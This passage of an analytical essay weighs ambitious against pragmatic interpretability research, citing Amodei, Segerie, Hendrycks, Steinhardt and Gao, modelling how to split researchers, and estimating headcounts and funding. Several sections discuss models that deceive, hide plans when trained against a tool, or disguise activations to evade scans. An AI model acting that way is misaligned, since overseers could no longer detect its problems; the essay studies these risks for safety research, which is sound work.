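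The first commenter still values most of the ambitious research programmes, because they seem especially likely to give researchers new abilities and to remain useful for very different AI systems. The commenter objects to justifying them by a goal that is probably impossible.

A researcher working on the third version would still differ from one working on an ordinary project. They would count a better explanation of a model as success even if it improved nothing else, and they would expect practical uses to take years. But a funder can't easily check either difference, so if a foundation reserved money for ambitious work, many applicants could describe ordinary projects in ambitious terms.

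### Who argues that the work needs protection

The case for protecting ambitious research requires showing both that it is valuable and that the field would do too little of it if everyone followed their usual incentives. Defenders of ambitious work rely on the second claim to very different degrees.

Gao defends the value of ambitious work but hardly argues for protecting it. Instead, he asks researchers to give more credit to rigour. The commenter who described the ceiling wants the field not to abandon ambitious work entirely, and suggests that people underrate programmes whose results still look limited, but doesn't say that funders or employers are driving researchers away. Bau does say that the field does too little research that helps people learn from AI systems, such as teaching humans things that only the systems have discovered. But he considers this a different and more important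 goal than the curiosity-driven science he was defending.

Ngo comes closer to an institutional explanation. He thinks a habit of reasoning has turned a generation of safety researchers away from fundamental questions, and he tentatively blames the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* gives the most institutional explanation, that the way people judge projects decides which ones survive, but it mostly asserts this without giving evidence.

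None of them makes economists' usual argument for subsidising basic research, which is that everyone can use the results, so no single company gains enough to pay for them. That argument would fit this case fairly well. One reader of Gao's post was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, but only as long as both kept publishing. For that to continue, both companies must keep paying for work their competitors can use.

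These diagnoses also call for different remedies. If Gao is right about credit, reviewers and colleagues can fix the problem without new money. If Ngo is right, the people who train young researchers need to encourage different questions. If the scoreboard argument is right, funders have the most to do, because they would have to judge some projects only by what researchers learned and keep paying for them even when a simpler method performed better on every task.

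## More of both, less of both, or a merged approach

Google DeepMind and Gao disagree about how to divide interpretability researchers between two kinds of work, but neither says much about how many there should be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants many more. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Dan Hendrycks, who both work on AI safety, think the field has attracted more effort than its results justify. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the non-profit research lab Transluce, would train AI systems to do the interpreting, and thinks this could give both camps what they want.

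### A race with capability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that interpretability was in a race with model intelligence. He wants a check-up for AI models, which he compares to an MRI scan. Developers would scan a model for problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. They would then retrain the model and scan it again, as a doctor rescans a patient during treatment.

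Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, a scan on that schedule would come at least three years too late. Anthropic's own goal, however, was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

Amodei thinks the effort would be worthwhile even if the race were lost, because every advance lets researchers find more of a model's problems. He therefore doesn't need to choose between full understanding and partial tools. He is proud that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one of its models, but thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case researchers have found about 3% at most. He also values practical exercises in which teams look for a planted flaw.

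Amodei partly answers the worry that models will learn to evade any tool companies train them against. He would have companies treat the scan like a hidden exam. They wouldn't train a production model on the results, and they would use the scan sparingly during a training run, because each use leaks a little information about what it tests.

He urges Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies to put more resources into interpretability, and warns them that Anthropic will try to turn it into a commercial advantage. He also wants more academics, including neuroscientists, to work on it, because much of the research is basic science that needs little computing power. He wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model, but he opposes mandating interpretability scans while nobody knows what such a law should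 require.

Amodei also wants governments to restrict exports of AI chips to China. He thinks this could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to make interpretability more reliable. This is the weakest part of his plan, because he doubts in a footnote that companies would slow down even within democratic countries, given how much money AI could make. He thinks truly compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence.

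All this assumes that interpretability is short of people and money. Goodfire's $150 million suggests that money was easier to find by early 2026 than Amodei's appeal implies. The case for adding more people is weaker if the large companies have also expanded their teams and the scan is no closer, or if new recruits mostly help with the next product release. Amodei also doesn't ask whether the same people could reduce risk more by doing something else, which is Segerie's main concern.

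### Doubts about what the tools can do

Segerie claims in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023) that whatever people hope to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. If a company announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, he would expect it to have relied mainly on ordinary prompting.

Segerie also doubts that a complete list of a model's features would show whether the model was safe. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous model or to one that is merely good at recognising guns. A deceptive model might also not be planning anything yet. He quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what to do in a jungle because it has never been in one.

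In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more generally that people should study large neural networks from the top down because the networks are complex systems. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. They also doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. A short explanation would miss rare cases, which are often where the risks lie.

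A paragraph is a very demanding limit for explaining a model. In a reply to Segerie, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a full explanation would probably be no more than 1,000 times shorter than the model itself. For a model with a trillion weights, that means at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Nobody could keep it all in mind, but it would still be useful if researchers could search it for answers to specific questions.

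Greenblatt was pessimistic for a different reason. He thought mechanistic work probably had to succeed on this scale to be useful at all. In 2023, when researchers replaced parts of a model with their explanations, the resulting model typically performed worse than a far smaller one, even though they had chosen parts that were easy to explain.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their theory with a list of disappointments. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months looking for the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one task. The parts they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In another case, a method for highlighting the important areas of an image gave almost the same picture after researchers set layers of the network to random values. That is a serious failure, but image highlighting belongs to explainable AI and was never meant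 to explain a network fully. The essay also came out before OpenAI published its sparse circuits.

They instead recommend *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, and strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he isn't a neutral judge. The method is also close to the probes and steering vectors that pragmatic researchers use. In practice, he is asking for less ambitious work and could be happy with much of what Google DeepMind proposes. Segerie wanted interpretability as a whole to have a smaller share of AI safety.

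Several people who replied to Segerie questioned whether his alternatives were any better. Hubinger thinks deception is even harder to deal with without interpretability. A deceptive model needn't write its plans down, and training it not to write them down might only teach it to hide them. Shah pointed out that some of Segerie's objections apply to any technique for building safer models, since any such technique might also make models more capable, and a model might learn to get around it. Ngo argued that the way to make AI safe by design, as Segerie wanted, is to understand what happens inside it.

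Segerie later reviewed his post and changed his mind on some points. SAEs had worked better than he expected, and he thought he had probably been wrong to fear that interpretability would significantly help companies build more powerful models. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal outside toy tasks, and he stood by his view of the field's priorities.

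### Claims about crowding, talent and money

Interpretability could have too many researchers even if its tools work better than Segerie thought. His evidence of overcrowding in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is mainly about beginners. At ARENA, an AI safety training programme, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons attracted about three times as many participants as other hackathons by the same organiser. Segerie was less confident that too many senior researchers worked on interpretability.

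These figures show what attracted newcomers in 2023, which may be quite different from how the whole field spends its time. They are also out of date, because ARENA and two similar programmes have since broadened what they teach, a change Segerie welcomed in his own review.

The person who ran that round of ARENA objected that the projects existed mainly to teach engineering and teamwork. Participants had often picked interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people who worked on it. The organiser had chosen it over a career in finance, not over other safety research. Another commenter guessed that many junior researchers would leave AI safety if they couldn't do work they found interesting. Two people's impressions are weak evidence, but funders should care whether they are right, because cutting places in interpretability helps other safety work only if the people who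 lose those places move into it.

A commenter worried that some promising university students they knew seemed to have put a lot of effort into mechanistic interpretability out of deference to the organisations that ran popular courses and the researchers who publicised open problems. If that is common, a funder could change the mix of research fairly cheaply by paying for different courses.

Segerie also says that most AI safety funding goes to technical alignment work and that governance is comparatively neglected, though he gives no figures. He would like Google DeepMind to use its prestige to write papers that help companies and governments coordinate, and to leave interpretability to people outside the labs. One commenter thought most research on coordination was shallow, because it helps people act now but doesn't teach them how to do better later.

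This argument about money applies best to philanthropies, which can move a grant from an interpretability lab to a policy institute. A company that closed its interpretability team would be unlikely to give the savings to a policy institute. Segerie's case would therefore be much weaker if philanthropies fund only a small part of interpretability research, or if they already give more to governance than to interpretability.

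Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field to give fewer resources to mechanistic interpretability, though not to stop all exploration. They complain that the work is popular because of the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers, not because of its results, and that it appeals to researchers with a mathematical taste for complete explanations. They don't show how much of the funding these influences account for. If the large companies have already moved most of their researchers to simpler, top-down methods, there may be little left to cut. Their complaint about Anthropic's influence would also look weaker if independent investors now fund much of the field, but the investors' independence would need checking, since Amodei writes that Anthropic itself invests in interpretability start-ups.

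### Training an assistant to interpret the model

Steinhardt wrote *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* in December 2025, partly in response to Google DeepMind and Gao. He thinks pragmatic researchers are right to ground their work in real behaviour and data but give too little weight to how networks build complicated computations from simpler ones. Ambitious researchers take this structure seriously, but he thinks their approach is very indirect and possibly impossible.

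His solution is to train an AI assistant that specialises in understanding another model. Researchers choose a task that the assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about the model's internals. The task might be to predict the effect of altering an activation, or to find the neurons that turn a behaviour on or off. They train the assistant on a large amount of data and design it so that people can extract what it has learned.

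Transluce's example is the Predictive Concept Decoder, which has two parts. An *encoder* reduces the model's activations to a short list of concepts, and a *decoder* predicts the model's behavior from this list alone. Researchers first train the system on many pairs of activations and outputs on web text, then train it further to answer people's questions.

In the two-neuron toy layer, the exam prompt produced the activation (7, 1). A good encoder would turn this into the list "test, arithmetic". If a researcher asks whether the model has recognised a test, the decoder can answer yes because "test" is on the list. If the encoder had passed on only "arithmetic", the decoder would have had no basis for that answer. The researcher can also read the list to see what the answer is based on.

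Researchers check the assistant by comparing its predictions with what the model does. Steinhardt also suggests asking it to make claims people can test, or rewarding it when its answers help a person do better at a task. A language model could stand in for the person during training.

Early results are promising. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *Predictive Concept Decoders* that their assistants became more accurate and easier to interpret as training scaled up. The assistants also revealed information that models hid or failed to report, including secret hints and concepts that researchers had implanted. But in cases like these, researchers already know the right answer. They would have no such clear answer to check against if a future model developed its own way of deceiving them.

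*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the describing model in an NLA can make things up. That objection partly applies here too. The decoder receives only the list of concepts, but it can still draw a wrong conclusion from a correct list.

The proposal also may not satisfy ambitious researchers. Steinhardt expects the assistant to get closer to a complete understanding of the model as the assistant gets larger and trains on more data. But Gao wants people to have that understanding, and the assistant would only give them a list of concepts and answers to particular questions. The assistant might also predict behaviour well without learning the mechanism, for instance by picking up which activations usually come before which words. Pragmatic researchers have less reason to object, since they can compare the assistant with a probe or a black-box method on the same task.

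Steinhardt's proposal would matter less to funders if most of the projects they support already combine the two aims. He considers it an advantage that the assistants can keep improving with more data and computing power. But if only frontier labs can afford to train assistants that work on the largest models, a non-profit such as Transluce could demonstrate the method without being able to use it on the models that worry people most.

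## How to work out a sensible split, and where the views part

Steinhardt's assistants might one day serve both aims, but for now funders and researchers have to decide how much of each kind of work to support. A simple model shows what that decision depends on. Its numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

### One formula and two forecasts

Suppose each kind of work is worth *p × v × ln(n)*, where *p* is the chance it succeeds, *v* is the payoff if it does, and *n* is the number of researchers working on it. The natural logarithm gives diminishing returns, so going from 10 researchers to 20 adds as much value as going from 20 to 40.

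One more researcher then adds roughly *p × v* divided by the number of people already doing that kind of work. If this figure is higher on one side, moving somebody there raises the total. The best split makes the two figures equal, so each side's share of researchers should be proportional to its *p × v*.

Suppose a field of 100 researchers currently has 40 on ambitious work and 60 on pragmatic work. An optimist thinks ambitious work has a 10% chance of a payoff of 100, and pragmatic work has a 60% chance of a payoff of 10. A sceptic gives ambitious work a 2% chance of success but agrees with the optimist about everything else.

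| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| *p × v* for ambitious work | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 |
| *p × v* for pragmatic work | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Best split, ambitious to pragmatic | 62.5 to 37.5 | 25 to 75 |
| Added by the next ambitious researcher | 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 | 2 ÷ 40 = 0.05 |
| Added by the next pragmatic researcher | 6 ÷ 60 = 0.10 | 6 ÷ 60 = 0.10 |

The optimist would move researchers towards ambitious work and the sceptic would move them away from it, because with these payoffs the advice changes direction at a 4% chance of success. Few people could say confidently whether the true chance is above or below that. Someone who thinks full understanding would do less for safety than these payoffs assume should also want a smaller share for ambitious work.

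Getting the split wrong does less harm than the heated argument over it might suggest. A group of 100 researchers divided 40 to 60 would achieve about as much as 90 in the ideal split by the optimist's figures, or about 95 by the sceptic's.

### Why a logarithm

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives some theoretical support for the formula. It considers a field with many separate problems, whose difficulty varies enormously and has little to do with their value. Suppose there are as many problems that take ten years of work as problems that take one year. Solving the harder batch takes ten times as much work but brings roughly the same benefit, so total benefit grows with the logarithm of the work done. For example, Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has followed a roughly straight line over time, although research spending grew exponentially.

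The theory is less reliable at the very start of a field, and interpretability is young. One study he cites, which counted leading contributors as a rough measure of progress, found that returns in new fields grew with the square root of effort instead. The best shares are then proportional to the square of *p × v*. The optimist would want 74 people on ambitious work and the sceptic 10, so their disagreement widens.

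The theory also fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and some people see full understanding of a network that way. An explanation covering 90% of a network might miss a deceptive mechanism in the other 10%. Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected returns on even a single problem are often logarithmic if nobody knows how hard it is. But a funder would see little return until somebody solved it.

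A logarithm also falls without limit as *n* approaches zero, so the formula will always put somebody on each kind of work, even one that is almost worthless. It therefore can't be used to argue that ambitious work deserves at least a few people, because using a logarithm already assumes this.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula doesn't account for projects that need a minimum number of people. If an ambitious project needs ten researchers and has five, one more adds nothing, but adding five at once might be the best investment in the field. Advice can therefore be right for each researcher individually and still leave a good project understaffed, so funders have to consider whole teams.

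A deadline reduces the value of slow work. Suppose the optimist sees only a one-in-five chance that ambitious researchers will finish before their results are needed. That cuts the optimist's 10% chance of success to 2%, so the optimist now wants the sceptic's split while still believing in the science. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that people should, other things being equal, favour work on risks that might come early, partly because he expects more people to work on such risks in future. This supports the extra weight that Google DeepMind gives to the next two to five years. But slow work also has to start early, because a ten-year project gains little from people who join in its ninth year. A team building a probe for a future model can wait until that model exists.

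One kind of work may also help the other. If ambitious researchers produced tools for pragmatic teams, and those tools were worth as much as the sceptic expects from ambitious work directly, the *p × v* of ambitious work would double from 2 to 4. The sceptic's best split would then be 40 to 60, which is the imaginary field's current split. Google DeepMind thinks that most of interpretability's contributions to safety are methods, because findings about today's models are rarely useful in themselves. It would welcome a complicated method from ambitious research if the method worked on a real task. Pragmatic work also helps ambitious work, for instance when pragmatic researchers build models with hidden goals that others can use to test their explanations.

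Finally, several teams may fail for the same reason. Five independent teams with a 10% chance each have a 41% chance of at least one success. If all five succeed or fail together because they rely on the same assumption about how networks store concepts, the chance is still 10%. A new approach can therefore be worth more than another team using an old one. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* lists varied options besides sparse models, including Anthropic's circuit tracing, which gives up some rigour to handle frontier models, and singular learning theory, a mathematical approach that might explain why trained networks generalise. A funder who counted all of these as "ambitious" would miss how well they spread the risk. Pragmatic and ambitious work can also share a weakness, since a model that learned to disguise its activations would make both harder.

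### What researchers do when nobody is in charge

The formula gives the best split for someone who can assign researchers to projects. Nobody can do that for the whole interpretability field, so it also matters how researchers divide themselves when each chooses a project independently.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Kitcher imagines chemists who want to discover the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images, or guess and build physical models. Everybody agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance, so each chemist sensibly chooses X-rays, and nobody is left to try the other method in case X-rays fail.

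He then imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win. As more people choose X-rays, each person's chance of winning falls, until some would do better by switching to guesswork. If adding workers quickly improves each method's chance of success, the chemists end up divided between the methods roughly in proportion to those chances.

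Some illustrative numbers show how much this can help. Suppose X-rays would succeed with a probability of 60% given unlimited workers, and guesswork with a probability of 30%. In one version of Kitcher's model, *n* workers achieve a fraction 1 − e^(−kn) of a method's full chance, where *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. For 100 chemists and *k* = 0.1:

| How chemists choose | X-rays to guesswork | Chance that somebody succeeds |
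|---|---|---|
| Each takes the more promising method | 100 to 0 | 60% |
| Each tries to win the prize | About 67 to 33 | 89% |
| A planner assigns them | About 53 to 47 | 89% |

The prize-seekers do almost as well as the planner. They can still get stuck on their current method if a new one needs a critical mass of researchers, because nobody gains by being the first to switch to it. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this by taking their students with them when they switch.

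His result implies that if the prize for each kind of work matched its payoff to the world, prize-seekers would divide roughly in proportion to *p × v*, the best split under the portfolio formula. But if ambitious researchers could expect only a fifth of the credit their work deserved, people with the optimist's beliefs would produce the sceptic's split. Gao alleges this kind of mismatch in complaining that researchers get little credit for rigour.

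Another philosopher, Michael Strevens, argued that giving all the credit to whoever finishes first brings scientists close to the best division of labor. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011), Muldoon and Weisberg object that this only works if scientists know how many people are on each project and how likely it is to succeed. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier project and a harder one, and rewarded each scientist for what they added to their project's chance of success. When the scientists could see only about half the distance needed to see everyone, most crowded into the easier project. When they could see less than about 30% of that distance, nobody worked on the harder one. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that rewarding only the winner would make the crowding worse.

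Interpretability researchers also lack the same information, which could lead either too many or too few of them to choose the harder, ambitious work. When Muldoon and Weisberg gave the scientists in their model differing beliefs about how easy the projects were, too many chose the easier project in a community of 500, and too many chose the harder one in a community of 50.

### Giving up too soon

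Kevin Zollman models a different danger, that a community may abandon a good idea because of bad luck. In his models, scientists choose between a treatment with a known success rate and a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. They use whichever they currently think is better and share their results with colleagues. If a few early trials of the new treatment go badly, everyone may drop it even if it is better, and nobody then collects the evidence that would show this.

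In Zollman's simulations of scientists choosing between two treatments, those who shared results with fewer colleagues were slower but more often right, because one unlucky set of results didn't convince everyone at once. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) re-ran the simulations under a wider range of conditions and found this advantage fragile. With ten scientists, it vanished once the better treatment worked at least 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the other. With 100 scientists and a much smaller difference between the treatments, those who shared results with everyone were right 99% of the time after about 20 rounds, while those who shared only with two neighbours were always right but took nearly 2,000 rounds.

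The need for *transient diversity*, a period in which people pursue competing ideas before they settle on one, was much more robust and held in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* likewise argues that many known ways to improve a group's solutions work by keeping more options open for a while. To achieve this, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer researchers who are stubborn or like to explore, and higher standards of evidence for accepting or rejecting a theory, to restricting communication.

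Funders could apply this to interpretability by paying a few teams to continue with an unfashionable method until an agreed review date. Google DeepMind, for example, stopped prioritizing SAEs because it thought they weren't useful enough to justify the field's investment in them. It may well be right, but if every team dropped SAEs at once because of the same disappointing results, nobody would still be working on them to discover a mistake.

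In these philosophical models, scientists choose their own projects, but many interpretability researchers work for companies that have a say in the choice. Kitcher also ignores differences in talent and keeps the number of researchers fixed. He assumes that people can recognise a correct answer when they find one, which is doubtful for a goal as hard to define as full understanding.

### Four questions that divide the views

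Most disagreement about what the next researcher should work on comes down to four questions: how researchers are divided now, which way institutions push them, whether someone else would do the work anyway, and how likely ambitious work is to succeed.

A careful count would show the present split, but it would have to classify projects by their goals rather than their tools, and measure working time rather than count names on papers. It might also settle whether to do more or less ambitious work, even if people still disagreed about that work's chances of success. In the model, the optimist and the sceptic would both want more ambitious work if fewer than 25 of the 100 researchers did it, and both would want less if more than 62.5 did, so they disagree only between those figures.

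Institutional pressure matters because it can change the split before advice takes effect. If the ambitious share were 40% and falling by five percentage points a year, it would reach the sceptic's ideal in three years without any encouragement, and then fall below it. The best evidence on whether curiosity or outside pressure has more influence would come from researchers whose circumstances change. If people choose more ambitious projects when they receive unrestricted funding, their previous funders were probably holding them back. If their choices stay the same, their own taste is the better explanation. Researchers who move between universities and companies offer a similar comparison, though some will have moved because they already wanted to do different work.

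Cotton-Barratt points out that research somebody doesn't do now will probably get done later, so a researcher's contribution is the extra progress that exists at each later date because they did it sooner. This could matter a great deal for pragmatic work, because companies have their own reasons to test and monitor their models. If companies would soon have done half of what the next pragmatic researcher does, that researcher's value falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and the sceptic, looking at a field split 40 to 60, no longer has a preference. To find out whether work would happen anyway, somebody could follow topics that a team or funder has dropped and record whether others took them up, and how quickly. If several groups publish the same result within weeks of each other, that also suggests that one group fewer would have made little difference.

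The chance that ambitious work succeeds is the hardest to estimate. Both sides could forecast whether GPT-1 will be fully interpreted, as Gao hopes, and a method that scored above zero on the strictest tests would also be a clear sign of progress. Researchers would also need to know how the effort grows with model size. If explaining a network ten times larger took only two or three times as much work, the optimist's 10% would start to look low. If it took a hundred times as much, even complete success with GPT-1 would be little evidence about frontier models. A lack of results would be harder to interpret, because a project that needs ten years and one that will never work can look the same after three. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance how much progress to expect by a given date, and how far to lower their estimates if it didn't come.

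## Estimates of where researchers and money are now

Nobody has published a count of how many interpretability researchers do ambitious or pragmatic work. A few people have tried to count AI safety researchers, and their figures allow a rough estimate for interpretability.

### A count by organisation

The most detailed public headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimates that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) and that non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, has about 500, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

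McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, and also used data from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He estimated each organisation's staff by checking its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, then making what he calls an intuitive guess. His technical list has 70 organisations, and he estimated that the 67 still active in 2025 had 604 full-time-equivalent staff in total.

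Ten of these organisations have the label "Interpretability". Anthropic has 40 FTEs, Goodfire 29, Transluce 15, David Bau's university group 12 and Timaeus, a research non-profit, 8. The other five have 18 between them. The ten have 122 FTEs in total, or 20% of the active technical total.

This share isn't very reliable, because McAleese gives each organisation only one label. McAleese counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, though the company also has safety teams that do other things. Google DeepMind's 30 people are listed under "Misc technical AI safety research" and OpenAI's 15 under "LLM safety", so the share leaves out any interpretability researchers at those two companies.

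Several commenters thought the count was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI with 10 FTEs, but a researcher there said the true figure was about 18. The researcher also said the list leaves out academics who work on safety without using the word, as well as many Chinese groups. McAleese agreed that he had really counted people at AI safety organisations, and said the big companies may have many employees who work on safety some of the time.

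Another commenter noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, and suspected that he keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years. If so, the commenter suggested, he might be undercounting by 50–100%, which would put the true technical total between about 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added more organisations and changed his method. He now assumes that each organisation has always had its present staff, which inflates the figures for early years. His reply explains much of the upward revision, but it doesn't show that the list for 2025 is complete.

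By a rough count, about four times as many people did non-technical safety work in 2025 as worked for organisations labelled as interpretability. This is relevant to Segerie's complaint that governance is neglected compared with technical work. The non-technical figure may be too high, because an employee of one university centre, which McAleese lists with 25 FTEs, thought only about a quarter of its work was specifically relevant.

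### Counts by topic and by paper

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field by research agenda instead of by employer. Six of its agendas cover much of interpretability:

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 150 |
| Sparse coding, mainly SAEs | 50–100 | 75 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 45 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 30 |
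| Extracting latent knowledge (what a model knows but doesn't say) | 20–40 | 30 |
| Model diffing (how further training changed a model) | 10–30 | 20 |

The ranges add up to 220–480 FTEs, but this counts some people more than once. For example, Lee Sharkey, who led the review of open problems, is listed in two entries on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) and *Reverse engineering*. The entries are also loose about whom they list, and the pragmatic one includes Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers.

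The reviewers say they specialize in almost none of these topics and spent only about two hours on each. They collected more than 3,000 links, used language models to help sort them, and asked 50 researchers for a quick check. A commenter still found three nonexistent paper titles in one entry. In the methods section, the reviewers explain how they found papers but not how they estimated staff numbers, so the ranges are best treated as informed guesses.

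Counting papers would rank the areas differently than counting people. Arb Research lists 44 outputs for sparse coding and 33 for reverse engineering, even though it estimates that twice as many people work on reverse engineering.

A dataset compiled in mid-2026 has the same problem on a larger scale. It covers 323 events in the history of AI safety, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, along with 129 actors and 18 research directions. A search for papers using terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders" was also part of the project, and it found 257 from 2024 and 657 from 2025. The number of papers therefore rose by 156% in one year, while technical safety staff have grown by about 21% a year on McAleese's trend, which makes paper counts a poor guide to the number of people. Perhaps each researcher wrote more papers, or more people outside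 safety organisations took up the subject or its vocabulary.

### An estimate by sector

This table uses McAleese's figures as a starting point to estimate how many interpretability researchers each sector had in late 2025. Everything in it beyond his figures is a guess.

| Sector | Basis | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Guesses: Anthropic 30–60, Google DeepMind 8–15, OpenAI 5–15 | 43–90 |
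| Start-ups | McAleese's 38 (Goodfire 29, Tilde 5, Guide Labs 4). Guess: the true number is up to twice as high | 38–76 |
| Universities | McAleese's 17 (David Bau's group 12, Max Tegmark's 5). Guess: 10–30 more groups with 3–5 FTEs each | 47–167 |
| Non-profits | McAleese's 27 (Transluce 15, Timaeus 8, Simplex 2, Decode Research 2). Guess: the true number is up to twice as high | 27–54 |
| Government | Guess: 5–10 of the 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute | 5–10 |
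| **Total** | | **160–397** |

The doubling for start-ups and non-profits is based on the commenter's view that McAleese might be missing half the field. It also allows for interpretability researchers at non-profits classified under other labels, such as EleutherAI.

The guesses for the labs are especially unreliable because a team can be much smaller than outsiders would expect from its reputation. According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the steering work on Sonnet 4.5, had five people.

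Universities account for about half of the gap between the low and high totals. Their researchers are hard to count because a professor may supervise one student working on circuits and three working on other topics.

The table suggests that most interpretability researchers work outside the frontier labs. Even with the highest guess for the labs and the lowest for everyone else, the labs employ 90 of 207 people, or 43%. With the opposite assumptions, they employ 12%. An assessment of pressure from AI companies therefore also needs to consider how much the labs influence researchers they don't employ.

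### Sorting people into ambitious and pragmatic

The definitions of ambitious and pragmatic work need a small addition to classify whole groups. A group can reasonably be called ambitious if it would welcome a more complete explanation of a network even if nobody could use it yet, and pragmatic if it values explanations only when they help with a chosen problem. Some groups do a lot of both kinds of work. Others fit neither definition because they study whatever interests them about a network without trying to explain all of it.

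The table applies this rule to seven groups. The staff figures are McAleese's, except those for the three labs, which are roughly the midpoints of the guesses above.

| Group | FTEs | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 | Mixed | Traces circuits, but also helps audit new models |
| Goodfire | 29 | Mixed | Sells interpretability, but also does basic research |
| Transluce | 15 | Mixed | Trains assistants intended to serve both aims |
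| David Bau's group | 12 | Neither | Bau defends following curiosity, without requiring a complete explanation |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | Pragmatic | Judges its work by proxy tasks |
| OpenAI | 10 | Ambitious | Builds sparse models that people can fully understand |
| Timaeus | 8 | Ambitious | Works on a mathematical theory of how networks learn |

Of these 131 people, 89 work for mixed groups. The ambitious share would be 14% if all 89 were doing pragmatic work and 82% if they were all doing ambitious work. Where people work is therefore a poor guide to which kind of research they do. Some of the categories are also debatable. OpenAI's interpretability researchers don't all work on sparse models, and Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists Bau under reverse engineering.

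Arb Research's FTE ranges for each agenda give another estimate of the split between ambitious and pragmatic work. The midpoints of these ranges add up to 350 FTEs. If reverse engineering and sparse coding count as ambitious and everything else counts as pragmatic, 225 of the 350 FTEs, or 64%, go to ambitious work.

That result depends heavily on counting SAE work as ambitious. Many researchers adopted SAEs in the hope of breaking a whole network into understandable parts, but Google DeepMind argues that SAEs have far too much approximation error to count as reverse engineering, and that they reveal what a network represents rather than how it computes. If SAE work is counted as pragmatic instead, the ambitious share falls to 43%.

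Much of the work on lie detectors and latent knowledge uses probes, and some of the researchers doing it may mainly want to learn how a model represents its beliefs. Counting both agendas as ambitious, along with SAEs, raises the share to 81%. Using the ends of Arb Research's ranges instead of the midpoints widens the possible results to between 26% and 91%.

The rule sorts work by its goals rather than its tools, so neither SAE work nor probing belongs entirely on one side. An ambitious share between 43% and 64% seems plausible, but only if the midpoints are roughly right and the double counting affects all six agendas equally. Even this narrower range is too wide to settle the argument. In the earlier model, the optimist wanted 62.5% of researchers on ambitious work and the sceptic wanted 25%, so at 64% both would want less ambitious work, while at 43% the optimist would want more.

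Google DeepMind finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded. It thinks most of the field favours curiosity-driven science, but it defines ambitious reverse engineering more narrowly and is less sure how much of that happens in practice.

Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 20 do pragmatic work, 20 are trying to explain whole networks and 60 are following their curiosity. Google DeepMind would be right that the field needs more pragmatic work, and defenders of ambitious work could also be right that very few people attempt it. Both could recruit from the other 60. A count with only two categories would hide this possibility, because it would have to assign those 60 people to one side or the other.

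### Why the money doesn't add up

Funding records are even harder to interpret. The 2026 dataset contains $763.6 million in individual grants to AI safety, of which only about $1 million is for interpretability as a research direction. Its compiler concludes that interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from its grants.

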